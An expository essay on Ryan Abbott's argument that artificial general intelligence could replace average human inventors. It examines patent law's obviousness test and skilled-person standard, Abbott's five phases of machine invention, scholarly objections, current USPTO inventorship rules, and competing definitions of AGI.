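# Artificial general intelligence as a substitute for human inventors in every technical field, and when that could happen

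## The claim that general AI will replace the average inventor

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system able to do any intellectual task that a person can do. In 2019 Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, argued that in perhaps twenty-five years AGI would compete with human inventors in every technical field and replace the average researcher. People would still invent, but less often, and they would need exceptional ability or an unusual insight.

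The argument comes from a patent law article, *Everything Is Obvious*, in the *UCLA Law Review*. In it, Abbott (2019) considered what should happen to the legal test for a patentable invention once inventive machines become ordinary research equipment. He spends only a few paragraphs on his forecast about inventors, which he uses to support a legal proposal. He also writes as an advocate, since he belongs to a group of patent attorneys who have filed applications for inventions that they credit to an AI system called DABUS. The legal question is still open. In January 2026 a judge at the European Patent Office said that the spread of AI could make a change in the test necessary, according to *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold* (Clarke-Williams, 2026).

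### Patents and inventors

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works. Patents limit competition and can hinder later research, so the law reserves them for inventions that are new, useful and not obvious. The last requirement is the main hurdle for most applications.

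A patent examiner compares an invention with the prior art, which is everything relevant that was publicly known before the inventor filed the application. The category is very wide. A US patent on a method of lost-wax casting was invalidated because Benvenuto Cellini had mentioned a similar technique in his sixteenth-century autobiography.

An invention is obvious if a "skilled person" would have reached it from the prior art. The skilled person is an imaginary worker of ordinary skill in the field, whom US courts describe as having ordinary creativity but no ambition to innovate. In 1851 the US Supreme Court struck down a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain, where earlier makers had used metal or wood, reasoning that a skilful mechanic could have made the change. European law has a similar test, under which an obvious invention lacks an "inventive step". Abbott's article depends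 on the fact that, under both tests, the more the skilled person knows and can do, the more inventions are obvious and the fewer earn patents.

US law also uses conception to decide who the inventor is. Courts define conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Showing that the invention works, by building or testing it, is a separate stage called reduction to practice. An assistant who builds the prototype to someone else's design is not an inventor, and a manager who asks for a result without suggesting how to achieve it usually isn't either.

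Abbott applies the same distinction to machines. An engineer who designs a battery and has a computer run simulations of it is still the sole inventor. If the engineer only lists the properties the battery should have, and the computer produces the design, the computer has done what would make a person an inventor. Abbott uses "inventor" in this functional sense throughout. The United States, the European Union and India still legally require inventors to be natural persons, as Singh, Sareen and Joshi explain in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*. Abbott's forecast does not need that rule to change, because companies could hand research over to machines whether or not anyone could patent the output.

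### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

Narrow AI, which Abbott calls "specific" AI, works on one kind of problem or in one domain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A later IBM product, Watson for Genomics, could analyse a patient's genome and propose a treatment plan, but it could not answer the patient's open-ended questions about symptoms. AGI is not limited to one kind of problem or domain. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task. Abbott expects AGI to become superintelligent by improving itself.

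Abbott's definition of AGI does not specify which person the machine has to match. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he placed as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Abbott describes AGI both as able to do any intellectual task a person could and as having "intelligence comparable to a person". The second description fits the lowest of Chalmers's levels. The first, read strictly, includes tasks that only the best inventors can do, so it requires AGI to be at least as capable as they are. The difference matters a lot for the people who, on Abbott's account, would still be inventing.

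### The five phases

Abbott divides the history and future of invention into five phases. For each, he says who invents, who or what should serve as the skilled person, and roughly when the phase occurs. "Present" means 2019.

| Phase | Who invents | The skilled person | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People | A person | Past |
| II | People, who outcompete narrow AI | A person aided by machines | Present |
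| III | People and narrow AI, competing | A person aided by machines, or narrow AI | Short term |
| IV | Narrow AI and AGI, competing with each other and outcompeting people | AGI aided by other machines | Medium term |
| V | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Long term |

Abbott dates the end of Phase I to 1998 or earlier. In 1998, the US patent office granted a patent on an invention that he attributes to the Creativity Machine, a system built on neural networks (programs that learn from examples). The date is uncertain because applicants did not have to disclose a machine's part in their work, and the applications in the publicly described cases named people as the inventors. Abbott also found that no patent was issued for a chip design attributed to Eurisko, an early AI program, although several references suggested that it had received one in the mid-1980s. Stanford University applied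 for the patent in 1980 and abandoned the application in 1984.

In phase II, machines sometimes invent, but human researchers remain the norm in every field. Abbott's example is an antenna that a computer program designed for NASA and that flew on one of the agency's missions. Far more often, computers make ordinary researchers more capable by searching the literature or testing variations on a human design.

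In Abbott's account, some fields reach Phase III before others. He thought machines might soon become the usual means of finding new uses for existing drugs, since that work is largely a matter of finding patterns in very large datasets. People might still do most of the work on new drug targets, the molecules in the body that a drug acts on. He therefore wanted patent offices to define fields narrowly when deciding whether a machine had become the standard researcher. In a worked example, he imagined machines doing most of the research on catalysts for refining petroleum about ten years in the future.

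Phase IV begins with AGI, which Abbott, drawing on surveys of experts, expects "perhaps twenty-five years from now", or about 2044. Because AGI is general, it would compete with human inventors in every field at once, and Abbott concludes that it is a natural substitute for the skilled person. Narrow AI would still be used for tasks it does better, such as screening a million compounds for use as pesticides, where brute computation is enough. Abbott does not consider this a serious limit on AGI, which could run the narrow program, incorporate it or write its own version.

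AGI would also change who chooses the problem. A person using narrow AI decides that a million compounds need screening and instructs the machine to screen them, whereas a person using AGI could just ask for a new pesticide. A chemical company could even ask for any new technology useful to its business, or for higher profits, and leave the machine to work out what to invent. Someone who skillfully formulates a hard problem may have a claim to be an inventor today, but there may be no such person in phase IV.

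People would continue to invent in this phase, "just not as much". Abbott describes two kinds of human inventor who would remain: a creative genius whose abilities exceed the human average, and a person of ordinary intelligence who has a groundbreaking insight. This understates what they would need. Once AGI is the skilled person, an invention must not be obvious to AGI, and Abbott says elsewhere in the article that inventive machines will be significantly more intelligent than today's skilled person and able to consider more prior art. Exceeding the human average would therefore not be enough. He is more exact when he discusses inventive machines in general, where he requires an insight that other such machines "could not easily recreate". He also gives two other ways to make a nonobvious invention there: building a machine that outperforms the standard ones, and giving a machine specialised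 data that the public does not have. He thought using such data was the most likely of the three, and it requires no special talent.

In phase V, AGI has improved itself into superintelligence and every invention is obvious to it, so no one could obtain a patent under the present test. Abbott's 2020 chapter *Everything Is Obvious*, in his book *The Reasonable Robot*, keeps this conclusion and the order of events, in which AI first augments average researchers and then replaces them.

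### An older and stronger claim

For phase V, Abbott quotes the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, then it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the next machine can repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

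Abbott's quotation ends there. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, reproduces Good's full sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers notes that Good expected the machine by 2000.

Abbott's claim about phase IV is weaker than Good's. It requires only a machine about as capable as an ordinary researcher, provided that the machine is general and companies can run many copies of it. Good's argument requires a machine far more capable than the cleverest human, and a chain of self-improvement. If self-improvement stalled at the human level, Good's conclusion would fail, but phase IV could still come about. In phase IV, some people still invent and their inventions still count, whereas Good's machine leaves people with no need to invent anything.

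### The argument in five premises

Abbott uses the idea of substitution in two ways. AGI may replace the skilled person, who is a legal benchmark, and it may replace the researchers who do the work. Under his proposed inventive machine standard, a machine becomes the skilled person in a field once using such a machine is the standard approach to research there. The benchmark is meant to follow research practice, so it can't be used as evidence for the forecast about research.

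Abbott expected the practice to change because human researchers are scarce and expensive to recruit and train, while software can be copied at no additional cost. He wrote that once Watson outperformed the average researcher in an industry, IBM might copy it and replace most of the workforce. As support, he cited an example from medicine. According to IBM, Watson interpreted a patient's genome and prepared a report in ten minutes, compared with about 160 hours for a team of experts. He acknowledged that this was routine analysis with known answers, and he gave no equivalent figure for inventing.

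Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs:

1. An AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can do will exist.
2. Inventing consists of such tasks, in every technical field.
3. This AI will arrive at about the forecast date, some twenty-five years after 2019.
4. Because it is cheap to copy, it will displace the average researcher.
5. People will then invent only by exceeding it, through exceptional ability or an unusual insight.

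Abbott cites experts for the first and third of these claims, but admits that they disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will arrive at all. He gives almost no argument for the second, moving directly from "any intellectual task" to "every field". The legal definition of an inventor makes that step easier than it should be, because conception is mental work by definition, so a machine that can do all mental work can conceive inventions in any field. But a researcher's job usually also includes reduction to practice, which in many fields requires laboratories, prototypes and trials.

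The fourth premise depends partly on price. Abbott says machines will replace people once they are "significantly more efficient" than human researchers. A machine could match the average researcher in quality and still cost more, because even if copying the software is free, each copy needs a computer to run on.

The fifth is partly a matter of definition. If the machine is the standard for what is obvious, anyone who earns a patent has exceeded it in some respect. The factual part is the prediction that some people will manage this, which again depends on how AGI is defined. Geniuses could clearly outperform a machine that equals an average researcher, but not one that can do whatever any person can do, unless some of their work falls outside "intellectual tasks".

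If one premise is false, the rest of the argument may still hold. If only the date is wrong, the same events happen earlier or later. If inventing in some fields involves more than intellectual tasks, those fields stay in phase III, with people and machines working side by side, while other fields move on. If companies keep their researchers and give them inventive machines to use, the fourth premise is false, but much of Abbott's legal conclusion still holds. He says it makes little difference to the result whether the skilled person is a machine or a person using one, because the average worker can invent either way. It makes a large difference to human inventors, who would lose their work if machines replaced them instead of serving as their tools.

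## The skilled person in patent law, and a machine in that role

Abbott calls AGI a natural substitute for the skilled person. Courts have imagined a skilled person who knows more than any real researcher but has only ordinary creativity, so a machine could fill that role without being very inventive.

### How courts define the skilled person

The phrase "a person having ordinary skill in the art", which patent lawyers shorten to PHOSITA, comes from section 103 of the US Patent Act of 1952. That section applies the test of obviousness to the invention as a whole. It replaced a harsher rule from 1941, when the Supreme Court required a new device to show a "flash of creative genius". Lower courts took this to exclude inventions that came from long experiment, so Congress added that how an invention was made cannot count against it. Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, concludes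 that an invention is not obvious merely because a machine produced part or all of it.

Congress did not define ordinary skill, and the Supreme Court has given only partial guidance. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), it told judges to establish the content of the prior art, the level of ordinary skill, and the differences between the invention and the prior art, and to consider any outside evidence, such as other people's failed attempts at the same problem. It gave no rule for deciding from those facts whether an invention is obvious.

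To set the level of skill, judges use five factors, which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, listed in *In re GPAC* (1995):

- the kinds of problem that arise in the field
- earlier solutions to those problems
- the speed at which innovations appear
- the sophistication of the technology
- the education of people working in the field

One factor may outweigh the others, and some may not apply. An older version of the list also included the inventor's education, but the Federal Circuit dropped that factor in 1984, observing that real inventors range "from ignorant geniuses to Nobel laureates". Courts assess the level of skill for the field as a whole, regardless of who made the invention.

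Courts have been less consistent about creativity. In 1985 the Federal Circuit wrote that the skilled person follows the conventional wisdom of the field and "is not one who undertakes to innovate". In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court credited the skilled person with some creativity, describing "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". The patent covered an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor at a fixed pivot point. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors already existed, and earlier documents recommended putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly. Carmakers also had a strong commercial reason to move from mechanical to electronic pedals. The Court held that combining the pedal and sensor in this way took only ordinary skill, and it invalidated the patent.

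Ordinary creativity is the ability to combine known things when the field already provides a reason to do so. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examiners' manual, quoted in Perritt's *Flash of Inspiration* (2026), compares this process to assembling a puzzle. Even when every component is familiar, a combination is obvious only if the skilled person would also have had a reasonable expectation of success.

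Courts credit the skilled person with much more knowledge than creativity. They presume that this person knows all the prior art in the field and any art from other fields that is reasonably pertinent to the problem. Lawyers call all of this "analogous art". Judge Learned Hand wrote of "a mythically omniscient worker in his chosen field", and in 1966 a court pictured an inventor in a workshop with every relevant document hanging on the walls. The restriction to analogous art is a concession to human limits. An examiner can cite a single document from any field to show that an invention is not new, but can combine several documents to show obviousness only if a real inventor might have consulted them.

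In Europe the skilled person can be a team. The European Patent Office's guidelines allow examiners to treat the skilled person as a research or production team in fields where people work that way. In *MedImmune v. Novartis* (2012), the English Court of Appeal judged an antibody patent from the standpoint of a team with backgrounds in immunology, molecular biology and protein chemistry. Abbott notes that US courts may never have expressly adopted the idea, although most US patents now name more than one inventor. A machine that replaces such a team has to cover several specialities and understand how they relate to one another.

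### How the level of skill varies

In 2001 a federal court in California considered a patent on wraps that keep flies off horses' legs. It decided that the skilled person in that field had some formal education but no special training.

In *Mobil Oil v. Amoco Chemicals* (1991), Mobil sued Amoco for infringing its patents on a group of zeolites, which are porous compounds, and on a process for using them as catalysts in petroleum refining. Amoco replied that the patents were invalid. At the three-week trial, Mobil's expert testified that the skilled person had a bachelor's degree and two or three years of experience, while Amoco's expert proposed a doctorate and several years of experience. Each proposal favored the side that offered it, since a patent owner generally gains from a low level of skill and a challenger from a high one. The court settled on at least a master's degree in chemistry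 or chemical engineering, or its equivalent, with two or three years of work in the field.

The choice of skilled person can also determine what that person would think of trying. In a 2006 case about textile dyeing, the Federal Circuit reasoned that a dyer might not combine two documents without explicit direction, whereas a designer of dyeing processes would draw on chemistry and systems engineering unprompted. A year later, it ruled on a case about treating ear infections with antibiotic drops. The trial judge had chosen a paediatrician or general practitioner as the skilled person, and the Federal Circuit corrected this to a developer of new medicines, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation.

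A claim that a machine has reached "ordinary skill" therefore means little unless it names the field. A program that could stand in for the designer of a fly wrap might be useless to a petroleum chemist. Abbott's fourth phase requires a machine that meets the standard in every field.

### Why matching the skilled person is easier than inventing

A valid patent requires an invention that would not have been obvious to the skilled person. A machine that exactly matched the skilled person in every field would therefore never produce a patentable invention. It could still be very useful, since much laboratory work consists of applying known methods to known problems.

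Abbott separates "skilled" machines from "inventive" ones. He places Microsoft Excel below both, as an automaton that applies fixed rules to problems with known solutions. IBM's Watson is closer to a skilled worker when it matches a cancer patient's mutations to published treatments, because the task is complex but the answers are already in the literature. If Watson were given unpublished data on how patients responded to a drug, it might discover that the drug works on a mutation nobody had connected with it, and such findings have traditionally been patentable. Whether a machine is inventive can depend on the problem and the data. The same is true of people, and Abbott remarks that almost anyone may have an inventive insight.

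He is less careful when he describes the skilled person as the average worker in a field. The skilled person does not undertake to innovate, which is a poor description of industrial researchers, because their employers pay them to try. A history by the legal scholar Jonathan Darrow, which Perritt summarises, helps to explain the confusion. Darrow uses a bicycle to illustrate four possible standards: a rider, a builder, a designer and a researcher who can invent new bicycle technology. The doorknob case of 1851 used the builder as the standard. Courts later moved towards the designer and, from the 1970s, sometimes towards the researcher. Darrow objects to using the researcher because a standard that high discourages people from inventing.

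Abbott's forecast depends on the top of that range. A machine equal to a competent builder or designer could serve as the legal benchmark in many cases, but it could not replace the average researcher if the average researcher sometimes invents. Evidence that AI has reached ordinary skill in the legal sense would therefore support Abbott's argument about obviousness without proving his argument about jobs.

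A machine has the advantage in knowledge, because software can search most of the prior art in a field and no person has read all of it. Abbott thinks that the obviousness test should no longer be limited to analogous art once inventive machines are common, because a machine working on an electrical problem could search medicine or culinary science just as easily. More inventions would then count as obvious, even if machines became no more creative.

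### Abbott's three changes to the standard

Abbott wants the standard to change in three steps as research practice changes. The first would add a sixth factor to the *GPAC* list, the "technologies used by active workers", so that judges picture a skilled person with the field's usual software. In 2019, he thought this change was already due.

The inventive machine standard comes next, and it takes effect separately in each field, or even for each type of problem, once inventive machines are the usual means of research there. To find out when a field has reached that point, Abbott would require applicants to declare when a machine has done work that would make a person an inventor. Applicants must already name every human inventor, and they can lose the patent if they leave one out. The patent office could then count the declarations in each of the narrow subclasses it uses to sort patents.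 Abbott chose inventive machines as the benchmark partly because no comparable records could show how widely researchers use software that is merely skilled.

His last step waits for AGI. If it arrives, it becomes the skilled person in every field, with narrow AI programs among its tools.

Under these rules, the results of inventing machines stop counting as inventive once a field uses such machines routinely. The reason is that the public accepts a patent's temporary monopoly in order to get inventions that it would otherwise get later or not at all. In *KSR* the Supreme Court warned that patents on advances that would occur "in the ordinary course" hold back progress. New compounds become advances of this kind once researchers throughout a field can get them from a machine on request. The machine is as capable as when its early results were patented, but every competitor now has one like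 it. In comments to the USPTO in November 2019, Abbott gave the modelling of protein folding as an example of work that once took inventive skill and could become routine with AI.

If the law kept a purely human standard instead, companies could patent the routine output of their machines. Abbott expects this to worsen a problem that already exists in some industries, where a firm must find, evaluate and license many patents before it can sell a new product.

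The rising standard also makes his forecast harder to check. Patents on machine-made inventions would become more common while the machines were ahead of their field and less common once everyone used them. A fall in the number of these patents could mean either that machines had taken over invention in the field or that they had turned out to be bad at it.

### One catalyst at three dates

To show how judges would apply the new standard, Abbott imagines the *Mobil* dispute arising at three different times.

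In 2019, most petroleum researchers are human, so the skilled person is still the chemist with a master's degree. But experts testify that such a chemist normally has access to a system like Watson, which holds details of every catalyst used in any branch of science and can test a proposed design and variations on it. The judge has to decide what the chemist would find obvious with that help. Suppose the disputed catalyst differs only slightly from one used in ammonia synthesis, and the computer could do all the work of checking whether it is suitable. The invention may then be obvious, even though a chemist without the computer might never have looked outside petroleum refining.

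About ten years later, researchers usually give a machine some data, specify how active and stable the catalyst should be, and ask for a design. The skilled person is now a machine, and the judge has to decide which one. Abbott prefers real systems to an imaginary one, because people already struggle to predict what an imaginary person would find obvious. He supposes that software from Google's AI company DeepMind has 35 per cent of the market and Watson has 20 per cent. If DeepMind's system alone were the standard, its own inventions would be the most likely to look obvious, which would penalise Google for its success. Abbott would therefore use several leading systems and reject a patent only if the invention was obvious to all of them. A company whose machine outperformed its rivals in some important respect could still get patents.

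In the version set twenty-five years ahead, AGI has taken over research in every field. A judge or examiner could ask it whether the catalyst was obvious. The patent office might arrange its own access, and in a lawsuit one of the parties might supply the system. If the court could not get access, it would have to rely on expert witnesses, as courts do today.

### Testing whether a machine can reproduce the invention

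A judge who has chosen a machine still has to determine what would be obvious to it. Abbott suggests testing whether the machine can reproduce the invention. An examiner would give it the problem and the prior art, and if it produced the substance of the patent application with sufficient ease, the invention would be obvious. This test could reduce hindsight bias, a serious problem in the present system because judges and jurors first read how the inventor solved the problem and then try to imagine not knowing the answer.

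Abbott would limit the machine's time in this test according to how researchers actually use such machines, because a program that produces partly random designs would eventually produce almost anything. For a petroleum catalyst, he suggests allowing a day, with access to all the prior art and other public data, but no private data. A health insurer might use private records on millions of members to find a new use for an old drug, and another machine without those records might not be able to repeat the discovery. The insurer could then get a patent even if its software was quite ordinary. Abbott compares this with the present rule, under which private data is not prior art, and the prospect of a patent encourages companies to produce new data.

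The result also depends on how the examiner words the problem, because too precise a description gives away part of the answer. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford who commented on a draft of the article, pointed out in Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018) that a person still has to define the problem for the machine, and that for many inventions finding the problem is the hard part.

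In 2019 Abbott doubted that people could reason well about what a machine would find obvious. Perritt, an emeritus law professor who holds fifteen patents, replies that people can now ask the machine. He gave ChatGPT and Claude two of his own patents, one for a radio transceiver and one for a drone that exercises dogs, and asked why anyone would combine them. Both systems answered that nobody would have a reason to. When he replaced the radio patent with one for a drone that herds cattle, Claude answered that the combination would probably be obvious, because both patents dealt with managing animals from the air.

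These were easy cases, which Perritt had picked for their contrast. In a fuller test on an existing patent, Claude reached the wrong conclusion because it relied on a document that was filed after the application and so was not prior art. Perritt also asked the systems for an opinion, whereas Abbott's test requires them to arrive at the invention without seeing it. A system could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

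Training dates cause a more serious difficulty. Obviousness depends on what people knew before the application, but a model trained afterwards may have learned from the published application or from products based on it, and could then reproduce the invention from memory. In 2024 the USPTO asked the public how the age of a model's training data should affect the assessment. Perritt proposes that any assessment by AI must cite specific documents and the dates they became available. That would expose the kind of mistake Claude made, but it would not show whether a model had reached the design independently. To establish that, an examiner would need, for every application, a model whose training ended before the filing date.

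### Objections to a machine standard

Ouellette doubted that a more capable skilled person would change many decisions, because few cases seem to depend on the level of skill. In her view, the real disagreement is over what "obvious" means, and replacing the person with a machine does not resolve it. Abbott acknowledges in a footnote that courts seldom make explicit findings about skill. Perritt, however, writes that courts and the USPTO's appeal board put considerable effort into defining the skilled person. In June 2025 he searched for documents mentioning both the skilled person and obviousness, and got 586 results from federal trial courts and 5,784 from the board. These figures show that lawyers often discuss the skilled person, but the person's level of skill may still rarely decide the case, as Ouellette argues. Her observation comes from disputes over small differences, such as whether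 a chemist has a master's degree or a doctorate, so it is weaker evidence about replacing the chemist with a machine that can produce and test thousands of designs.

Ouellette's other main objection is that companies still need patents on obvious medicines, because only the prospect of high prices later persuades anyone to pay for clinical trials. Many promising drug candidates are already obvious in the sense that a competent chemist would think of trying them, and better software will increase their number. Abbott cites an industry estimate that each new drug approval takes about $2.2 billion and eight years, but replies that governments can reward companies in other ways, including prizes, grants and tax incentives. The United States already gives makers of new biologics, which are medicines derived from living organisms, twelve years without competition from copies, whether or not they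 hold a patent. Ouellette accepts that such measures could work in theory but isn't sure that giving up patents is wise.

This exchange raises a choice between two ideas of obviousness. Judges now consider how hard it would have been to think of the invention. Many scholars, including Ouellette, would rather consider whether the public would have got the invention without offering a patent. Abbott is open to this economic approach and suggests judges could give more weight to an invention's development cost and its chances of success beforehand. A drug that was expensive to develop could then earn a patent even if any machine could have proposed it. The choice affects which inventions deserve patents but has little bearing on whether machines will do the inventing.

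Romm argues that the existing test works for AI without amendment. In *Graham* the Supreme Court held inventors to the knowledge that modern conditions make available, and in *KSR* it credited the skilled person with enough sense to use ordinary tools. Romm imagines a team that works for five years on something an average researcher could have produced in days with the AI that everyone else in the field uses. Romm would deny the team a patent, because a reward would encourage it to ignore standard equipment, but would grant one to someone who builds a better AI system than the rest of the field has and invents something with it. Abbott would reach the same results with his sixth factor, so on this point he and Romm disagree mainly about whether the rule needs to be written down.

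Abbott and Romm differ more sharply over disclosure. Romm expects that if applicants had to report their use of AI, examiners would assume everyone in the field had the same system. This would repeat the old mistake of judging the field's level of skill by the inventor's own education. Applicants who had paid for better machines would then face a higher standard than their competitors. Abbott's plan to use totals for each subclass would reduce that risk, but examiners would still see the declaration in each application they handled.

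Romm also warns that a machine standard could lower the bar by leaving out what people contribute. To show that people and machines do better together, Romm cites a 2016 study in which an AI program looked for cancer in images of lymph nodes. The program had an error rate of 7.5 per cent and a pathologist 3.5 per cent, but their combined error rate was 0.5 per cent, because they tended to make different mistakes. If research works the same way, a machine alone is a weaker benchmark than a person using one. Whether it does depends on how good the machine is, and a 2016 study of one diagnostic task is not enough to decide the question for research in general or for later systems. A judge could also avoid the problem by taking a person with an inventive machine as the standard, which Abbott considers an acceptable alternative. Romm defends the present test as one that should hold "unless or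 until AI exists with human-like intelligence", which is the point where Abbott's last step begins.

Others wanted to keep the test human because they thought the machines were not good enough. Reinbold wrote in *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test* (2020) that the fear of everything becoming obvious assumed an independent, creative AI that did not exist. Reinbold proposed a "person having ordinary skill in AI", whose skill level would depend on how far the user controlled the process by setting objectives and choosing the data and machine learning method. The American Bar Association's intellectual property section also wanted to keep the human standard that year, on the understanding that inventors have access to current tools. Perritt cites a 2024 article by Kenny Truong that opposes a machine standard on the ground that AI could not yet innovate without people.

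These are objections to acting too early, and they weaken as AI improves. Reinbold expressly leaves autonomous machine inventions outside the proposal, and allows that the standard for them may one day be the AI itself. The user-control test has another weakness even in the period it covers, because it measures how much one inventor did, while the rest of patent law measures what the field could do. A user might carefully direct every stage of a project and still produce something that any competitor's machine would have produced.

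Perritt accepts that the skilled person now has AI, and argues that the USPTO should recognise the leading systems as available to skilled people, since someone in any field who did not use them would be unusual. He expects patents to survive because he believes machines can experiment without limit but cannot have flashes of insight. A legal test based on insight would bring back the question of how an invention was made, which Congress removed in 1952, and Perritt concedes that an inventor's account of a sudden idea would not prove anything. He argues that such ideas leave a gap that nobody can bridge by working forward from the prior art. If so, examiners can look for the gap and ignore how the inventor crossed it. Patents would then survive only as long as machines failed to cross such gaps.

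A patent application must also explain the invention well enough for the skilled person to make and use it. This requirement would be easier to meet if the skilled person had AI, because they would need less explanation. Perritt warns that applicants may describe their inventions vaguely and rely on the machine to supply the details. He would still require enough specific information to show that the applicant actually had the invention.

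### The present rules

Stephen Thaler, who created DABUS, listed it as the inventor of a food container and a flashing signal light in patent applications that the US, British and European patent offices refused. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only natural persons can be inventors. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (28 November 2025) requires examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor or joint inventor. An applicant who files first in a country that accepts AI inventors cannot claim that filing date in the United States if the foreign application named only a machine.

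The guidance compares AI to laboratory equipment and research databases. People who use it can still be inventors if they conceived the invention themselves. Conception requires "a particular solution to the problem at hand", not just a general goal or a research plan. The USPTO also withdrew its February 2024 guidance, which had applied the rules for joint inventors even to one person working with AI. The office now reasons that AI is not a person, so there is no second inventor to consider.

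Perritt thinks the examples issued with the older guidance are still useful. In one, two people ask an AI system to design a transaxle, a combined gearbox and axle, for a remote-controlled car. Accepting its design, or even building it, does not make them inventors, but experimenting with alternatives and changing how the parts fasten together does. A manager who oversaw the AI's training with no transaxle in mind is not an inventor.

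On this reasoning, an executive who asks AGI for a new pesticide has supplied only a goal, and the resulting invention would legally have no inventor. The present guidance is less definite about someone who reads the machine's answer, understands it fully and then files an application. Under the guidance, AI may "generate ideas" and still be a tool of the person who conceived the invention, but the guidance does not define when a person has conceived an idea that a machine produced in full. This question may seldom come up in practice, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors.

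*Thaler* settled who can be an inventor, but not how much AI the skilled person is assumed to have. The USPTO asked the public about this in July 2024, including whether the "person" must be human and how the office should decide which AI tools are in common use. Messinger reports in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that officials later said the office's own AI models apply the conventional standard, in which the skilled person is not given a wide-ranging AI tool. The office is watching for new court decisions. In Europe, the judge who raised the issue in January 2026 said that AI could make a change necessary, not that the European Patent Office had already made one.

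The two American positions are hard to reconcile. Inventors may use AI as they would any other equipment, but the office's own models compare the results with the abilities of someone who lacks wide-ranging AI. Where AI is already standard in a field, this is the leniency that Abbott warned about, and it counts against Romm's confidence that the existing test will adjust by itself. The rule on inventors would also undermine the records that Abbott wants to collect. He proposed that applicants declare when a machine has done an inventor's work, but he also wanted the law to recognise the machine as an inventor, so that applicants would not be penalised for honesty. Under the present rule, an applicant who declared that a machine alone had conceived the invention would give the office a reason to refuse the patent.

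## What it takes to match the skilled person in every field

Abbott's fourth phase depends on AGI competing with human inventors in every field. A machine must do the average researcher's intellectual work at least as well as that researcher does, whether the field is petroleum chemistry or wraps that keep flies off horses. The average researcher is a better standard here than patent law's skilled person, who does not try to innovate, because the forecast is about people who invent for a living.

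Most published definitions of AGI require something other than matching the skilled person in every field. They differ in which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, whether physical work is included, how much the machine may cost, and whether a single system must do everything. Abbott includes every intellectual task, excludes physical ones, and sets no limit on cost. His AGI is a single general system, which may use other programs as tools.

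### Definitions based on jobs

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimated when the world would have high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would arrive, defined as the point when people could build machines that do the same for any occupation. Both definitions are stricter than the every-field condition in most respects, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. They are looser in that they allow different machines to do different tasks.

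An earlier survey, from 2019, used a more exact wording. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machines had to be "collectively" able to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a much looser standard for invention, because research makes up a small part of all economic activity and machines could meet the standard while failing at research in every field.

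HLMI and FAOL both concern what is possible, regardless of what companies choose to do. The survey's wording for FAOL requires only that people could build the machines, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes FAOL as also requiring economic deployment. The report defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is looser than the every-field condition, because a system could meet it and still fail in whole fields.

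The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote words the definition differently, as a system that outperforms the best people on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

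The main LEAP definition is stricter about skill and cost than the every-field condition, but looser about coverage. An industrial chemist may spend most of the week reading, analysing data and writing reports. A machine that did this well but never proposed a useful new compound might still meet the definition, because the missing tasks could fall within the permitted 10 per cent. The definition also excludes occupations that are mainly physical, which may include some of the bench scientists and technicians that experimental fields depend on. Its standard is fixed at professional performance in 2025, whereas the average researcher will improve as tools improve.

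### Definitions based on mental ability

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI". A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, and its pesticide designs would presumably be compared with those of pesticide designers. The system need not perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and recognise when it needs help.

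Competent AGI comes closest to Abbott's description of a machine comparable to an average researcher. It is a looser standard, though, because Morris and colleagues expect that a system would have to master a very high share of tasks but probably not all of them. They reason that people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence but not for the every-field condition, since a chemist who is bad with machinery is generally intelligent but couldn't replace a mechanical engineer.

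*Defining AI Agents* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2026) replaces the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system masters. On a scale like this, a system that matches the skilled person in every technical field would need the highest degree of generality within technology, but it could be poor at everything else.

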